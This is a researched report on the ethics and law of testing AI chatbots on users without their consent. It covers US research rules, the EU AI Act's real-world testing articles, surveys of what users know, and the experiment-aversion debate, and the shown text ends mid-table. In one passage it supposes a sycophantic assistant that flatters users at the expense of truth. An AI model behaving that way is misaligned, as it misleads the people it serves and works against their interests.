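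The commission addressed the worry that asking people spoils the results. It said researchers may withhold some details if doing so is truly necessary, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if they have an adequate plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. Often they can tell people that they will not reveal some features of the study until it is over. They must always answer direct questions truthfully, and they should distinguish disclosures that would ruin the study from those that would merely inconvenience them. By this standard, Facebook should have truthfully told anyone who asked whether they had been in the emotion experiment.

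### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule turned many of these ideas into binding US regulation. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

A human subject is a living person whom a researcher gets information about through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as an intervention, so a person can be a subject without ever meeting the researcher. If the information comes from an intervention, people are still subjects even after their names are deleted.

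The rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the department has adopted the rule. It usually covers a university study with a federal grant, but usually not a company's self-funded study of its own customers. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's continuously updated edition of the rule, still listed the same sections in June 2026.

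If the rule applies and no exemption fits, an IRB must approve the study before it starts. The board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. Facebook's standing group of five employees would not have qualified because it had no outsider. An institution's managers can reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they can't approve one that it hasn't. The company boards that Meyer describes, by contrast, are mostly advisory.

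Researchers must also get informed consent. They have to tell people that the study is research and explain its purpose, length, procedures, foreseeable risks and possible benefits. They must also say how far they will keep records confidential, whom to contact with questions, and that people can refuse or leave at any time without penalty. Researchers have to start with the information that would most help someone decide whether to join, and they can't make anyone give up legal rights as part of consenting. A company's terms of service alone would be very unlikely to meet this standard.

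An IRB can waive consent, though. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* quotes an older version of the rule, which has four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

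The current version keeps all four and adds a fifth, which requires researchers who use identifiable information to show that they could not practicably do the study with anonymous information. "Minimal risk" means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations.

These conditions resemble the ones Meyer proposes for company tests. But under the Common Rule, researchers can't decide for themselves whether their study meets them.

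### One test, run through the rules twice

Suppose Maria's company wants to know how friendly its assistant should be. For two weeks, the assistant uses a warm tone with 500,000 randomly chosen users and a neutral tone with another 500,000. The company counts how often users come back and uses software to estimate how often they mention feeling lonely.

The users in this story have the same experience whether a product team reads the results, picks a tone and files the report, or the company's researchers plan from the start to publish a paper on whether friendlier chatbots make people lonelier.

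| | Kept internal | Planned as a published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a systematic investigation? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it designed to produce generalizable knowledge? | Arguably not | Yes |
| Are the users human subjects? | Only if the test is research | Yes |
| Does the Common Rule apply if the company pays for everything? | Normally not | Normally not |
| Does it apply if a federal grant pays? | Only if the test is research | Yes |

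Whether the rules apply depends on whether the work is meant to produce generalizable knowledge. The researchers' work is, because they want a finding about people and chatbots in general, while the product team only wants to know which tone suits this assistant.

The definition of research depends on what an investigation is designed to do and does not mention publication. If the product team decided a year later to turn its report into a paper, that would not change what it had set out to learn. A study designed to discover something general about people would be research even if the company kept the findings secret and used them in every later product, although nobody outside the company could tell.

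The line between research and practice makes more sense in medicine, where a doctor must act in a patient's interest even when the research rules don't apply. When a chatbot test doesn't count as research, its users have neither ethics review nor a doctor to protect them.

The Common Rule normally applies to neither version when a company funds its own research, so the difference between them has little legal effect. A journal might ask for proof of ethics review before accepting the paper. A university partner might have its own board review the study, though Cornell's board did not review the Facebook study.

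If a federal grant pays for the planned paper, the researchers could use an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" only if all the participants are adults who agree in advance. These interventions are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend anyone. One of the rule's examples is having people play an online game. A silent test would not qualify, and neither would a test that included teenagers, even with their agreement.

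The researchers would therefore need IRB approval, and they would probably ask the board to waive consent. The board would have to decide whether a change of tone carries more than minimal risk for someone who is already lonely. This is hard to judge because minimal risk is measured against daily life, and if daily life now includes chatbots that change without notice, almost any new version could look like an ordinary risk. A cautious board might instead compare the test with the rest of the person's life.

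The board would also have to decide whether asking users for consent is practicable. The company can send a message to every account, and OpenAI and MIT obtained consent for their trial of chatbot voices. Users who knew exactly what the researchers were counting might write differently, but the company could tell them about the study without revealing that.

A board might still approve the silent test on condition that the company told users afterwards. In that case, Maria would not have been asked for consent, even under the full rules. But at least one person from outside the company would have looked at the plan before the test began, and Maria would eventually have found out about it.

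### Company research outside the rules

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It adds a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and results.

The Menlo Report also encourages researchers to consider everyone a study might harm, including people they never interact with. In a chatbot test, that could be someone who receives an email the assistant drafted. The report is advice, however, and does not legally require a company to have its tests reviewed.

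AI researchers often do not report following basic practices for research on people. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) examined papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers involved collecting new data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethics review and 17.5% reported getting participants' consent.

At NeurIPS, 53.6% of these papers reported review and 43.8% reported consent, compared with 9.9% and 2.6% at AAAI. McKee used a language model to read the papers, so the figures may contain some errors. Researchers may also have asked for consent without mentioning it. But the sample could not include unpublished A/B tests, which are the tests outsiders know least about.

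McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, borrows the idea of generalizable knowledge from the Common Rule, but McKee's definition of a participant does not depend on who funds the research. It covers living people who contribute information to researchers, "particularly" in systematic investigations that aim to produce generalizable knowledge. Much company research on how people use AI seems to fit this definition. The planned paper on tone clearly does, and the internal test might.

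Like Mollen, McKee thinks people should be able to choose whether to take part in research, in the real world as well as in the laboratory. He also worries about research by companies, whose commercial interests may conflict with those of the participants and who have far more money and legal knowledge than the participants do. Some companies ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before trying a new model, and the legal language may scare them out of reporting a real danger.

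Koko, a small mental health service that connects people in distress with volunteers, tested the limits of the rules. In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder, announced that Koko had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Volunteers could send the model's draft or edit it first. Morris reported that people rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those volunteers wrote alone. He also said Koko had soon withdrawn the feature because simulated empathy felt empty.

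Morris told critics that the consent rules did not apply. If he meant that the Common Rule did not cover a privately funded service, he was probably right. It would be much harder to argue that the rule covered Koko but exempted the test. The exemption for benign interventions applies only if people agree in advance and the researcher has no reason to think they will be offended. A person who asks for comfort and gets a message partly written by a machine may well be offended.

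Koko's test also looks more like the study planned for publication than the internal one. It examined a general question, whether a language model can comfort people in distress, and Morris made the results public. If the law covered everything that meets the definition of research, regardless of who funds it, Koko would probably have needed a review board's approval.

### The DETOUR Act

US Senator Mark Warner, who had asked the FTC to look into the Facebook study, introduced the DETOUR Act with Senator Deb Fischer in 2019. The bill would have made much of this argument unnecessary by barring online services with more than 100 million monthly users from dividing people into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without their informed consent. The companies would also have needed independent review boards and would have had to tell users regularly about experiments meant to increase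 engagement.

This ban did not depend on federal funding or on generalizable knowledge. At a large enough company, it could have covered the tone test whether or not anyone planned to publish. Meyer's objection that companies run too many tests to ask about each one would also have applied to it. Even a test of button colours might count as a behavioral experiment if the company measured how often people clicked.

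Senators introduced the bill again in 2021 and 2023, but Congress passed none of these versions. The 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### When European law requires consent

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for certain tests, regardless of who pays for them or whether anyone hopes to publish the results. This requirement applies only to AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the main high-risk areas, which include education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration.

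A company developing software that ranks job applicants may want to try it on real applicants before selling it. It could do this in a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme run by a public authority. To run the test elsewhere, it must send a plan to the national authority and get approval under *Article 60* of the AI Act. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.

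The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must report serious incidents. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If the software wrongly ranked an applicant last, for example, the employer would have to be able to ignore that ranking.

The company must also get each applicant's informed consent before the test begins. Article 61 of the AI Act requires it to explain clearly what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. It must also tell applicants how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that they can refuse to take part or leave without giving a reason. The company has to date and document their consent and give them a copy. Anyone who leaves can demand that the company delete their personal data.

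This is stricter than the Common Rule in one respect, because an ordinary company can't get a waiver by arguing that the risk is minimal or that asking for consent is impractical. The only exception is for law enforcement, where asking might make the test impossible. Even then, the test must not harm the people in it, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

None of this would have helped Maria in March. A general office assistant is not usually a high-risk system. Even if hers had been, Article 60 covers tests before a system goes on the market, while companies run most A/B tests on products people already use. The Act also defines a real-world test as a temporary one that helps to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas Maria's company was checking which answers users preferred.

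A research preview does not fit Article 60 well either. The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a preview for paying subscribers would be unlikely to qualify. Under the Act, supplying a system commercially puts it on the market, even if the company charges nothing. Calling a release "research" would therefore probably not free the company from the Act, but releasing the system would take it outside Article 60.

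This gives people more say before a product goes on sale than afterwards. The company with the hiring software needs applicants' consent for its trial under Article 60. Once the software is on the market, the company could compare two versions on other applicants without meeting that requirement. The rest of the Act might still restrict what it does, and EU data protection law would still apply to the applicants' personal data.

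### The changes of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended these rules. Companies can now also use Article 60 to test high-risk AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

A new Article 60a covers another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. Each EU country can choose whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. A country that allows them must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission before using it. Each company must also agree a testing plan with the relevant authority.

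Article 60a keeps the requirements for informed consent and the right to withdraw. It leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because nobody can undo a car's decision to brake. These changes will affect participants in self-driving car trials, but not ordinary chatbot users.

The amendments also changed when parts of the Act take effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not move, so Articles 60, 60a and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. But the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

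As a result, companies can already follow the official procedure for testing whether their systems meet requirements that are not yet binding. Until December 2027, the company with the hiring software has little legal reason to do so, because it can put the software on the market without meeting those requirements and then test different versions on real job applicants.

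## What users know about being tested on

Companies rarely have to tell anyone when they run an A/B test on a chatbot, so most users know only what they have noticed, read or guessed. No published study seems to have asked users directly whether they think they are in experiments, what they think "research preview" or "experimental" means, or why they think a chatbot sometimes shows them two answers to choose from. Researchers have asked related questions, such as whether people know that companies train models on their conversations, but the answers are only indirect evidence of what users know about testing, and some are much less relevant than others.

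General awareness of AI doesn't help users much in knowing when they are being tested on. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 96% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. But Maria could have read about AI every day in March without learning that her assistant was running on one of two sets of instructions.

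### Forty people and a research chatbot

The closest thing to a study of a research preview from the user's perspective comes from Meta. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) recruited 40 Americans to try a research chatbot in 90-minute sessions. Participants signed a consent form, chatted for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Each received $100.

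Behrooz and colleagues list several reasons for releasing research chatbots to the public, including collecting conversations, finding safety failures and running A/B tests, but they did not ask participants whether they had thought of any of these. Participants rated their willingness to contribute to AI research by giving feedback at close to 4 out of 5 on average. However, they already knew they were in a study, so the result can't show whether ordinary users know when they are in one.

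The study offers more evidence on how well people can judge risks. Some participants were confused about what the chatbot could do, partly because the word "chatbot" suggested customer service, and this confusion would make it hard to judge what might go wrong.

It also included a small experiment in which half the participants saw a simple abstract face in the chat window. They rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 among those who didn't see the face. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies, though most of the other differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Yet most participants did not think the face had affected them. One said, "I didn't really notice it, but I like it."

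These people could see the change but couldn't tell how it had affected them. Users in a silent A/B test of a system prompt have even less information. Participants also found it hard to keep the evaluation in mind. One explained that they were absorbed in the chat and wouldn't assess it until afterwards. Similarly, someone who reads a "research preview" label when switching on a tool may have stopped thinking about it by the time they give the tool an important file.

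### Mistaking what a chatbot is

Some users misunderstand more basic things than testing. *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings* (Ellis, Hamer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 617 people who had exchanged messages with a large health system's chatbot. The chatbot was a computer program that nobody monitored in real time, but 33.9% of respondents failed to identify it as such.

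That figure combines false beliefs with uncertainty. Of the 209 people who didn't answer correctly, 101 thought a person was watching the computer in real time, 34 thought they were talking to a real person, and 74 said they didn't know. About 22% of all respondents had a false belief and 12% were unsure. Only a fifth of the people invited replied, and the researchers oversampled some ethnic groups, so the rates may not hold for all the health system's patients.

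People with more than a four-year degree had about six times the odds of answering correctly as people with a high school education or less. Studies of clinical trials found a similar pattern.

Ellis and colleagues asked about supervision rather than experiments, so their survey is mainly relevant to risk. For example, a patient who thinks a nurse is reading the conversation may describe a worrying symptom and wait for her to step in. The survey also suggests that users can misunderstand labels. The chatbot introduced itself as a "virtual assistant", a phrase people also use for human assistants who work remotely. The label "research preview" could be just as ambiguous.

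*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 98% of the participants who had seen no label still said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. But recognizing a chatbot is much easier than working out why it behaves differently than it did last week.

### Feedback buttons and paired answers

Many users know that AI companies learn from the feedback they choose to give. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 63% had asked for a second answer and rated it against the first, and 29% had written comments. The main reason that commenters chose most often was to "contribute to AI development".

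This is the best evidence that some users understand the purpose of what the company collects. However, the respondents were unusually interested in AI. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited them partly through AI forums and screened many of them with questions about giving feedback, and 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Even in this group, about a third of the 78 people who had not used any of the feedback features said they hadn't known about them, which was the most common reason for not using them.

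People who wrote comments also knew when they were contributing. The survey had no question about whether people knew that a company can also learn from users who never click on anything.

It also didn't ask about the notice that shows two answers side by side, which appears in Cooper and Zafiroglu only in a screenshot from a year later. The evidence on that notice comes from individual complaints. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, the ChatGPT user who wanted to opt out called it A/B testing and said they deleted the chat whenever it appeared. They had asked ChatGPT about the notice, and the reply also called it A/B testing. In another thread, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user called the notice A/B testing after it interrupted a distressing conversation.

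Some users recognize when they are in a test. But both of these people were posting on OpenAI's own community forum, where readers are more likely than most to know the term "A/B test". They may also have learned to expect a notice when they are being tested on. Ordinary A/B tests come with no notice, so a user who expects one will wrongly conclude that she isn't in a test.

### What people know about training

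Recent surveys have asked more often about training, another way companies learn from users, and their results seem to conflict. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) started with 3,270 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and in the summer of 2024 surveyed 906 of them who used a chatbot at least once a week. Most of the 906 did not know that their data could be used to train models, or that they could opt out.

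But Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British people who used chatbots at least monthly and found that 75.8% had heard of companies training models on users' chats. The difference may be partly because Malki and colleagues explained model training at the start of their survey, after finding in a pilot that some people didn't know what it was. Reading the explanation may have made some participants think they had heard of it before. The participants were also well educated, and about 70% had a degree. The larger survey is probably the better guide to ordinary users.

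An American survey from June 2026 is closer to Grosse and Ebert's result. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026), 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that companies use people's conversations for training. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and stands to benefit from such findings. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026), DuckDuckGo ran the survey itself, using an online panel of 1,944 adults, and did not weight the results. The survey also included people who don't use AI.

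These surveys show whether people realize that one purpose a company has for their conversations is to improve its models. Around half may not. Some find out much later. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harm from AI, quotes someone who had "only just found out" that a platform's users had been supplying training data for two years. Such posts show that some people are surprised, but not how common this is.

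The surveys are still a poor substitute for asking users about tests. Training concerns what the company takes from a user, while an A/B test also changes what the user gets. Someone can know all about training and never suspect that they are in a test. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. On average, these users doubted that their conversations would stay private, but they may still have assumed that everyone else was using the same ChatGPT.

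### What people know about the details

Far fewer people know the details of training than know that it happens. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 39.8% had heard that a company's staff may read users' chats. Only 28.9% knew that they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so.

Many also misunderstood what opting out does. Malki and colleagues showed participants a picture of a settings page and asked what would happen if they turned training off. Just over half (54%) correctly said that the company would stop using their data in future but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the company would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought the setting would do nothing.

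Misunderstanding an opt-out from model training is similar to misunderstanding the right to leave a trial, and it is relevant to the risks users face. A person who types something private and then opts out may believe that she has taken back what she shared. She may also think that opting out removes her from experiments. It does not necessarily do so, because a company can compare how often two groups of users return without training a model on anyone's conversations.

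Most users would be unaware of a company's experiments even if its privacy policy described them fully, because few people read these policies. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users and found that they seldom read privacy policies. The researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, so the sample may not be typical. But only 23.7% of the British users that Malki and colleagues surveyed had read the policy of a chatbot they used.

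### Earlier evidence from social media

Earlier studies of social media users found the same lack of awareness. Eslami and colleagues reported in 2015 that many Facebook users did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds, so they could hardly have suspected tests of the filtering. In 2018, Fiesler and Proferes reported that few Twitter users had known that researchers could use their public tweets. Their study is relevant to whether people know they are in research at all, but researchers who only read tweets don't change anything for the people who wrote them.

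Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, came closer to asking about experiments. They surveyed 499 Americans who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. Most (84.8%) were at least slightly aware that academics sometimes use social media data. The researchers then listed ways of interacting with users and asked which ones academics had used in experiments. Two-thirds picked creating fake accounts, 51.8% sending private messages and 42.9% posting publicly on users' profiles, all of which academics had done in experiments.

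The survey is therefore directly relevant to whether people know about tests, but it covers experiments by academics, not companies. Respondents who picked an item from the list may also have been guessing. They may also believe that researchers run fake accounts without suspecting that one of those accounts has ever written to them.

Straub and colleagues, Grosse and Ebert, and Malki and colleagues all recruited their participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who regularly answer academics' questions for money probably know more about research than the average user. If so, these surveys make the public look better informed than it is.

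Other researchers assume that people don't know. UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, says Facebook's tool for testing advertisements is attractive partly because participants "are unaware they're part of an experiment". That is very likely true of most of them, but the school didn't measure it.

### How to measure the parallel misconception

A direct study would need a company's help, because only the company knows which version each user got and why. Suppose Maria's company let independent researchers interview people who were in its March test of shorter answers and people who weren't. The researchers should invite users at random rather than recruit them from a research panel or a forum.

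They would also have to avoid giving away the answer. Malki and colleagues kept the word "privacy" out of their invitation so as not to influence people, and these researchers could similarly invite users to a study of "how people understand AI assistants". They would explain the rest at the end. The interview could then follow the one that revealed the therapeutic misconception, moving from open questions to the person's own case:

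1. Why do you think your assistant answers the way it does at the moment?
2. Does everyone on your plan get the same version? If not, how does the company decide who gets which?
3. Some companies assign versions at random. What does "at random" mean to you?
4. How do you think the company chose your version?

The first two questions measure unawareness, and the interviewer must ask them before mentioning random assignment. The last two identify people who understand the procedure but don't believe it applied to them. Researchers should record what people know about the test separately from how they think they got their version, because different combinations of the two mean different things.

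| | Thinks the company chose her version to suit her | Does not think so |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know about the test | A false belief that nobody gave her reason to doubt | Unaware, but not mistaken about why she got her version |
| Knew about the test | The closest match to the therapeutic misconception | Probably understands how she got her version |

To learn whether knowing about a test is enough to prevent the mistake, the researchers need to interview people who already knew about one. A silent test may have very few such people, so the researchers should also interview users from a research preview and an announced rollout.

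A patient who thinks a drug trial's doctors adjusted her dose to suit her is usually wrong, but an AI assistant may adapt to its user. Some assistants store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later answers. If Maria said the assistant's answers were short because she had once asked for short ones, she might be partly right. The interviewer would therefore need to ask about the version and the personal settings separately, and check both against the company's records.

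To find out whether people understand the risks, an interviewer could ask them to name a disadvantage of being in an AI company's experiment. Someone who answers "I might get the worse version" has understood something about the experiment. The answer "It might make mistakes" is less informative because it is true of any chatbot.

Researchers could find out what a label like "research preview" means to people by showing it to them without a definition. In *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2023), interviewers did this with six labels websites use for their reasons for collecting data, such as "Performance and Functionality". They stopped after 23 interviews because they were no longer hearing anything new. A similar number might be enough to collect the main meanings people give to "research preview", though not to estimate how common each one is.

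The researchers would need a questionnaire and many more people for that. They could borrow a method from *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, in which Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to rate 12 short scenarios each. The scenarios were drawn from a set of 864 that varied seven features of a study. The new scenarios could vary whether the company announced the test, whether it assigned versions at random, and what it hoped to learn. People would then say why they thought the user in each scenario got her version. This would show which facts change people's beliefs, but not what they believe about their own assistant.

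A questionnaire also has to allow for people who say yes too easily. In the experiment on AI labels, 29.5% of people who had seen no label said they remembered one. Only 39.8% of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard of staff reading chats, but 91% thought it was possible once the survey described it. Asking users whether a company might be testing on them would therefore make them look far more aware than they are.

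This is why the study needs people who were not in the March test. Suppose 40% of the users in the test say that the company was trying out a different version on them that month, but so do 30% of the users outside it. Let k be the share of tested users who really knew, and assume the rest said yes at the same 30% rate as the outsiders:

k + 0.30(1 − k) = 0.40

This gives k = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would run from about 9% to 20%. Most people who said yes would not have detected anything. Some may have sensibly reasoned that companies are always testing something, so the questionnaire should ask why they said yes.

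At the end, the researchers could show each person the version she had received and ask for her reaction. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showing 18 ChatGPT users personal details that a model had inferred from their chat histories. Those users could download their chats and give them to the researchers, but users can't download a record of the tests they have been in. If the company supplied one, Maria could find out why her answers had changed in March.

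## Whether people object once they are told

If Maria learned about the March test and said she would have agreed to it, her not having known would seem less serious. A company might even argue that it doesn't need to ask, because most people would say yes. Two teams of psychologists have studied how people judge experiments like this and reached opposite conclusions. One thinks many people object to experiments even when they accept every option being compared, while the other thinks people object to an experiment only when they object to something it does.

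### Badges and posters

In her defence of testing without consent, Meyer had predicted that people would judge an experiment more harshly than an untested change. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. They were looking for what is now called experiment aversion, which means disapproving of a comparison between two policies while accepting either one by itself.

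In the first study, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. One group read that he would print the steps on the back of every doctor's ID badge. Another read that he would hang a poster in every treatment room. The rest read that he would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Everyone rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74.

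None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Meyer and colleagues read people's explanations in four of the studies. Of those who rated an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. About a quarter of those who rated an experiment objected to the experimenting itself, for example by saying that the director was treating patients like guinea pigs.

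Outside medicine, the pattern was weaker in scenarios about self-driving cars and retirement savings, and it hardly appeared in one about basic income. Education and scientific knowledge made almost no difference to people's ratings, and doctors and nurses reacted much as the public did.

### The worst version in the experiment

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, ran six studies of corporate experiments and found no aversion to experimentation itself. When people accepted every change in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the changes unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the change by itself.

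In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gave the example of a company that wants its employees to go to the gym. People don't mind if it pays some of them €5 a visit to see whether that works. They do mind if it fines some of them for staying away, but they would mind the fine even if it weren't part of an experiment. He thinks Facebook's mistake was to make people's feeds sadder, and that users would have been angrier if it had done so to everyone. His explanation doesn't fit all the comments Hallinan and colleagues collected, since some people were shocked that Facebook experimented on users at all.

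### Averages and least favourites

The two teams disagree mainly about what to compare an experiment with. In Meyer and colleagues' study, each participant rated only one option, so the researchers compared the experiment's average rating with each policy's. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that this can make people look averse to experiments when they aren't. It proposes comparing each person's rating of the experiment with the same person's rating of the policy they like least.

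An invented example shows the difference. Three people rate a flattering chatbot, a blunt one, and an experiment that compares them.

| | Flattering version | Blunt version | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Ann dislikes flattery, Ben dislikes bluntness, and each rates the experiment the same as the version they dislike. Neither has shown any objection to experimenting, although their average ratings, 3.5 for each version and 2 for the experiment, could be mistaken for experiment aversion. Only Cara has shown an objection, because she rates the experiment below both versions.

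The same thing could have happened in Meyer and colleagues' retirement scenario. About 19% of people objected to each of the two savings policies, and 37% objected to the experiment. If nobody objected to both policies, 39% of people objected to one of them, and so had a reason to object to the experiment even if they didn't mind experimenting.

Dietvorst and colleagues couldn't check this directly because nobody had rated both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both, measured how strongly the two ratings were correlated, and used that correlation to pair the original participants' ratings. Across seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated that the policy each person liked less would average 3.44. The experiments averaged 3.48, so the aversion had disappeared. Meyer's team objected to calling this a correction because it relied on new data.

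Dietvorst and colleagues attributed the objections in the other two scenarios, the hospital reminders and a comparison of blood pressure drugs, to the way the scenarios were described. Only people who read about the hospital experiment learned that the director had two ways to prevent deaths and would use just one for each patient, apparently for no good reason. They might have objected to that without objecting to experiments.

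The teams also asked slightly different questions. Meyer's team asked whether a decision was appropriate, while Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, in a study they planned in 2018, asked, "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" People may be more willing to call something okay than appropriate.

### Asking the same people about every option

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate the two policies and the experiment in one of five scenarios, a test their critics had asked for. In every scenario except the one about self-driving cars, people on average rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. In the retirement scenario, for instance, the least favourite policy averaged 3.77 and the experiment 3.36.

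Across the five scenarios, 24% of people were like Cara, objecting to the experiment but to neither policy. The critics' explanation can't account for them. But people were divided about experiments, with 37% ranking the experiment as the best of the three options and 44% ranking it as the worst. The average ratings tend to hide this division.

Other researchers have found that the aversion depends on how an experiment is described. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies of medical scenarios with people from several Western countries. They found aversion when they copied one of the original studies exactly, but no general aversion in the six studies where they changed details such as the tense of the description. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*,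 replied that the six studies changed too many things at once to show which mattered. They added that some of the measures did show aversion, and that the long descriptions may have bored people.

For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed about 2,900 members of the public and 2,100 clinicians during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated an experiment comparing two policies below both policies, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. They also report that aversion weakens, but does not disappear, when the description says people will be asked for consent.

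A sizeable minority of people seem to object to experiments, at least in surveys, and its size varies a lot with the subject and the wording. Simonsohn told Esade that experiment aversion is "a myth", which goes too far, but it would also be wrong to say that people in general oppose experiments.

### Testing a flattering chatbot

Suppose Maria's company wants to compare its usual assistant with a new, sycophantic version, which tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. If Mislavsky's team is right, users will object to the test about as much as to the flattery, or somewhat less. The company could survey users about the flattering version first and drop it if they find it unacceptable. It could then tell everyone about its other tests without much fear of a backlash.

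If Meyer's team is right, some users would object even if the company compared two harmless greetings instead of testing flattery. The company might respond by giving everyone an untested version or by continuing to test in secret, and Meyer and colleagues worry about both reactions. Neither would be good for Maria, who could get the flattering version permanently without anyone having measured its effects on people.

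Simonsohn's advice to leave out objectionable policies is easier for a gym to follow than for an AI company. A gym knows beforehand that a policy involves a fine, but an AI company may not know that a new model flatters people until many of them have used it. The survey would also have to describe the flattery, and people might accept an assistant described as "warm and encouraging" but reject one described as praising bad business plans, even if both descriptions were of the same assistant.

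People might object less if the company admitted that it didn't know which version was better. In the pandemic surveys, one of the best-liked experiments compared two kinds of COVID-19 vaccine, and 65% of the public ranked it above choosing one of the vaccines for everyone. Vogt and colleagues suggest this was because people could see that nobody yet knew which vaccine was better. In the earlier studies, by contrast, some people defended an untested policy or criticised an experiment, arguing that the experts already knew, or should have known, what worked.

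The parallel misconception may matter most for people's reactions here. If Maria believes that the company chose her version to suit her, she will think she lost something through random assignment. She has less reason to mind if she knows that the company had no idea which version suited her. This is only a plausible guess, however, because nobody in these studies was rating a chatbot.

### Slow searches and sad feeds

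In *Ethical-Response Survey Report* (2014), Schechter and Bravo-Lillo asked people about particular experiments, most of which researchers had already run. They surveyed 99 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 32 people called for jury service in Seattle. Schechter handed out 105 questionnaires outside the courthouse, each with a five-dollar bill taped to the envelope.

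The researchers asked people whether they would want someone they cared about to take part, because people may find it easier to imagine that others are vulnerable than to admit that they are themselves. The table shows how many of the Mechanical Turk workers said no for some of the experiments.

| Experiment | Said no |
|---|---|
| Asking people their favourite colour | 5% |
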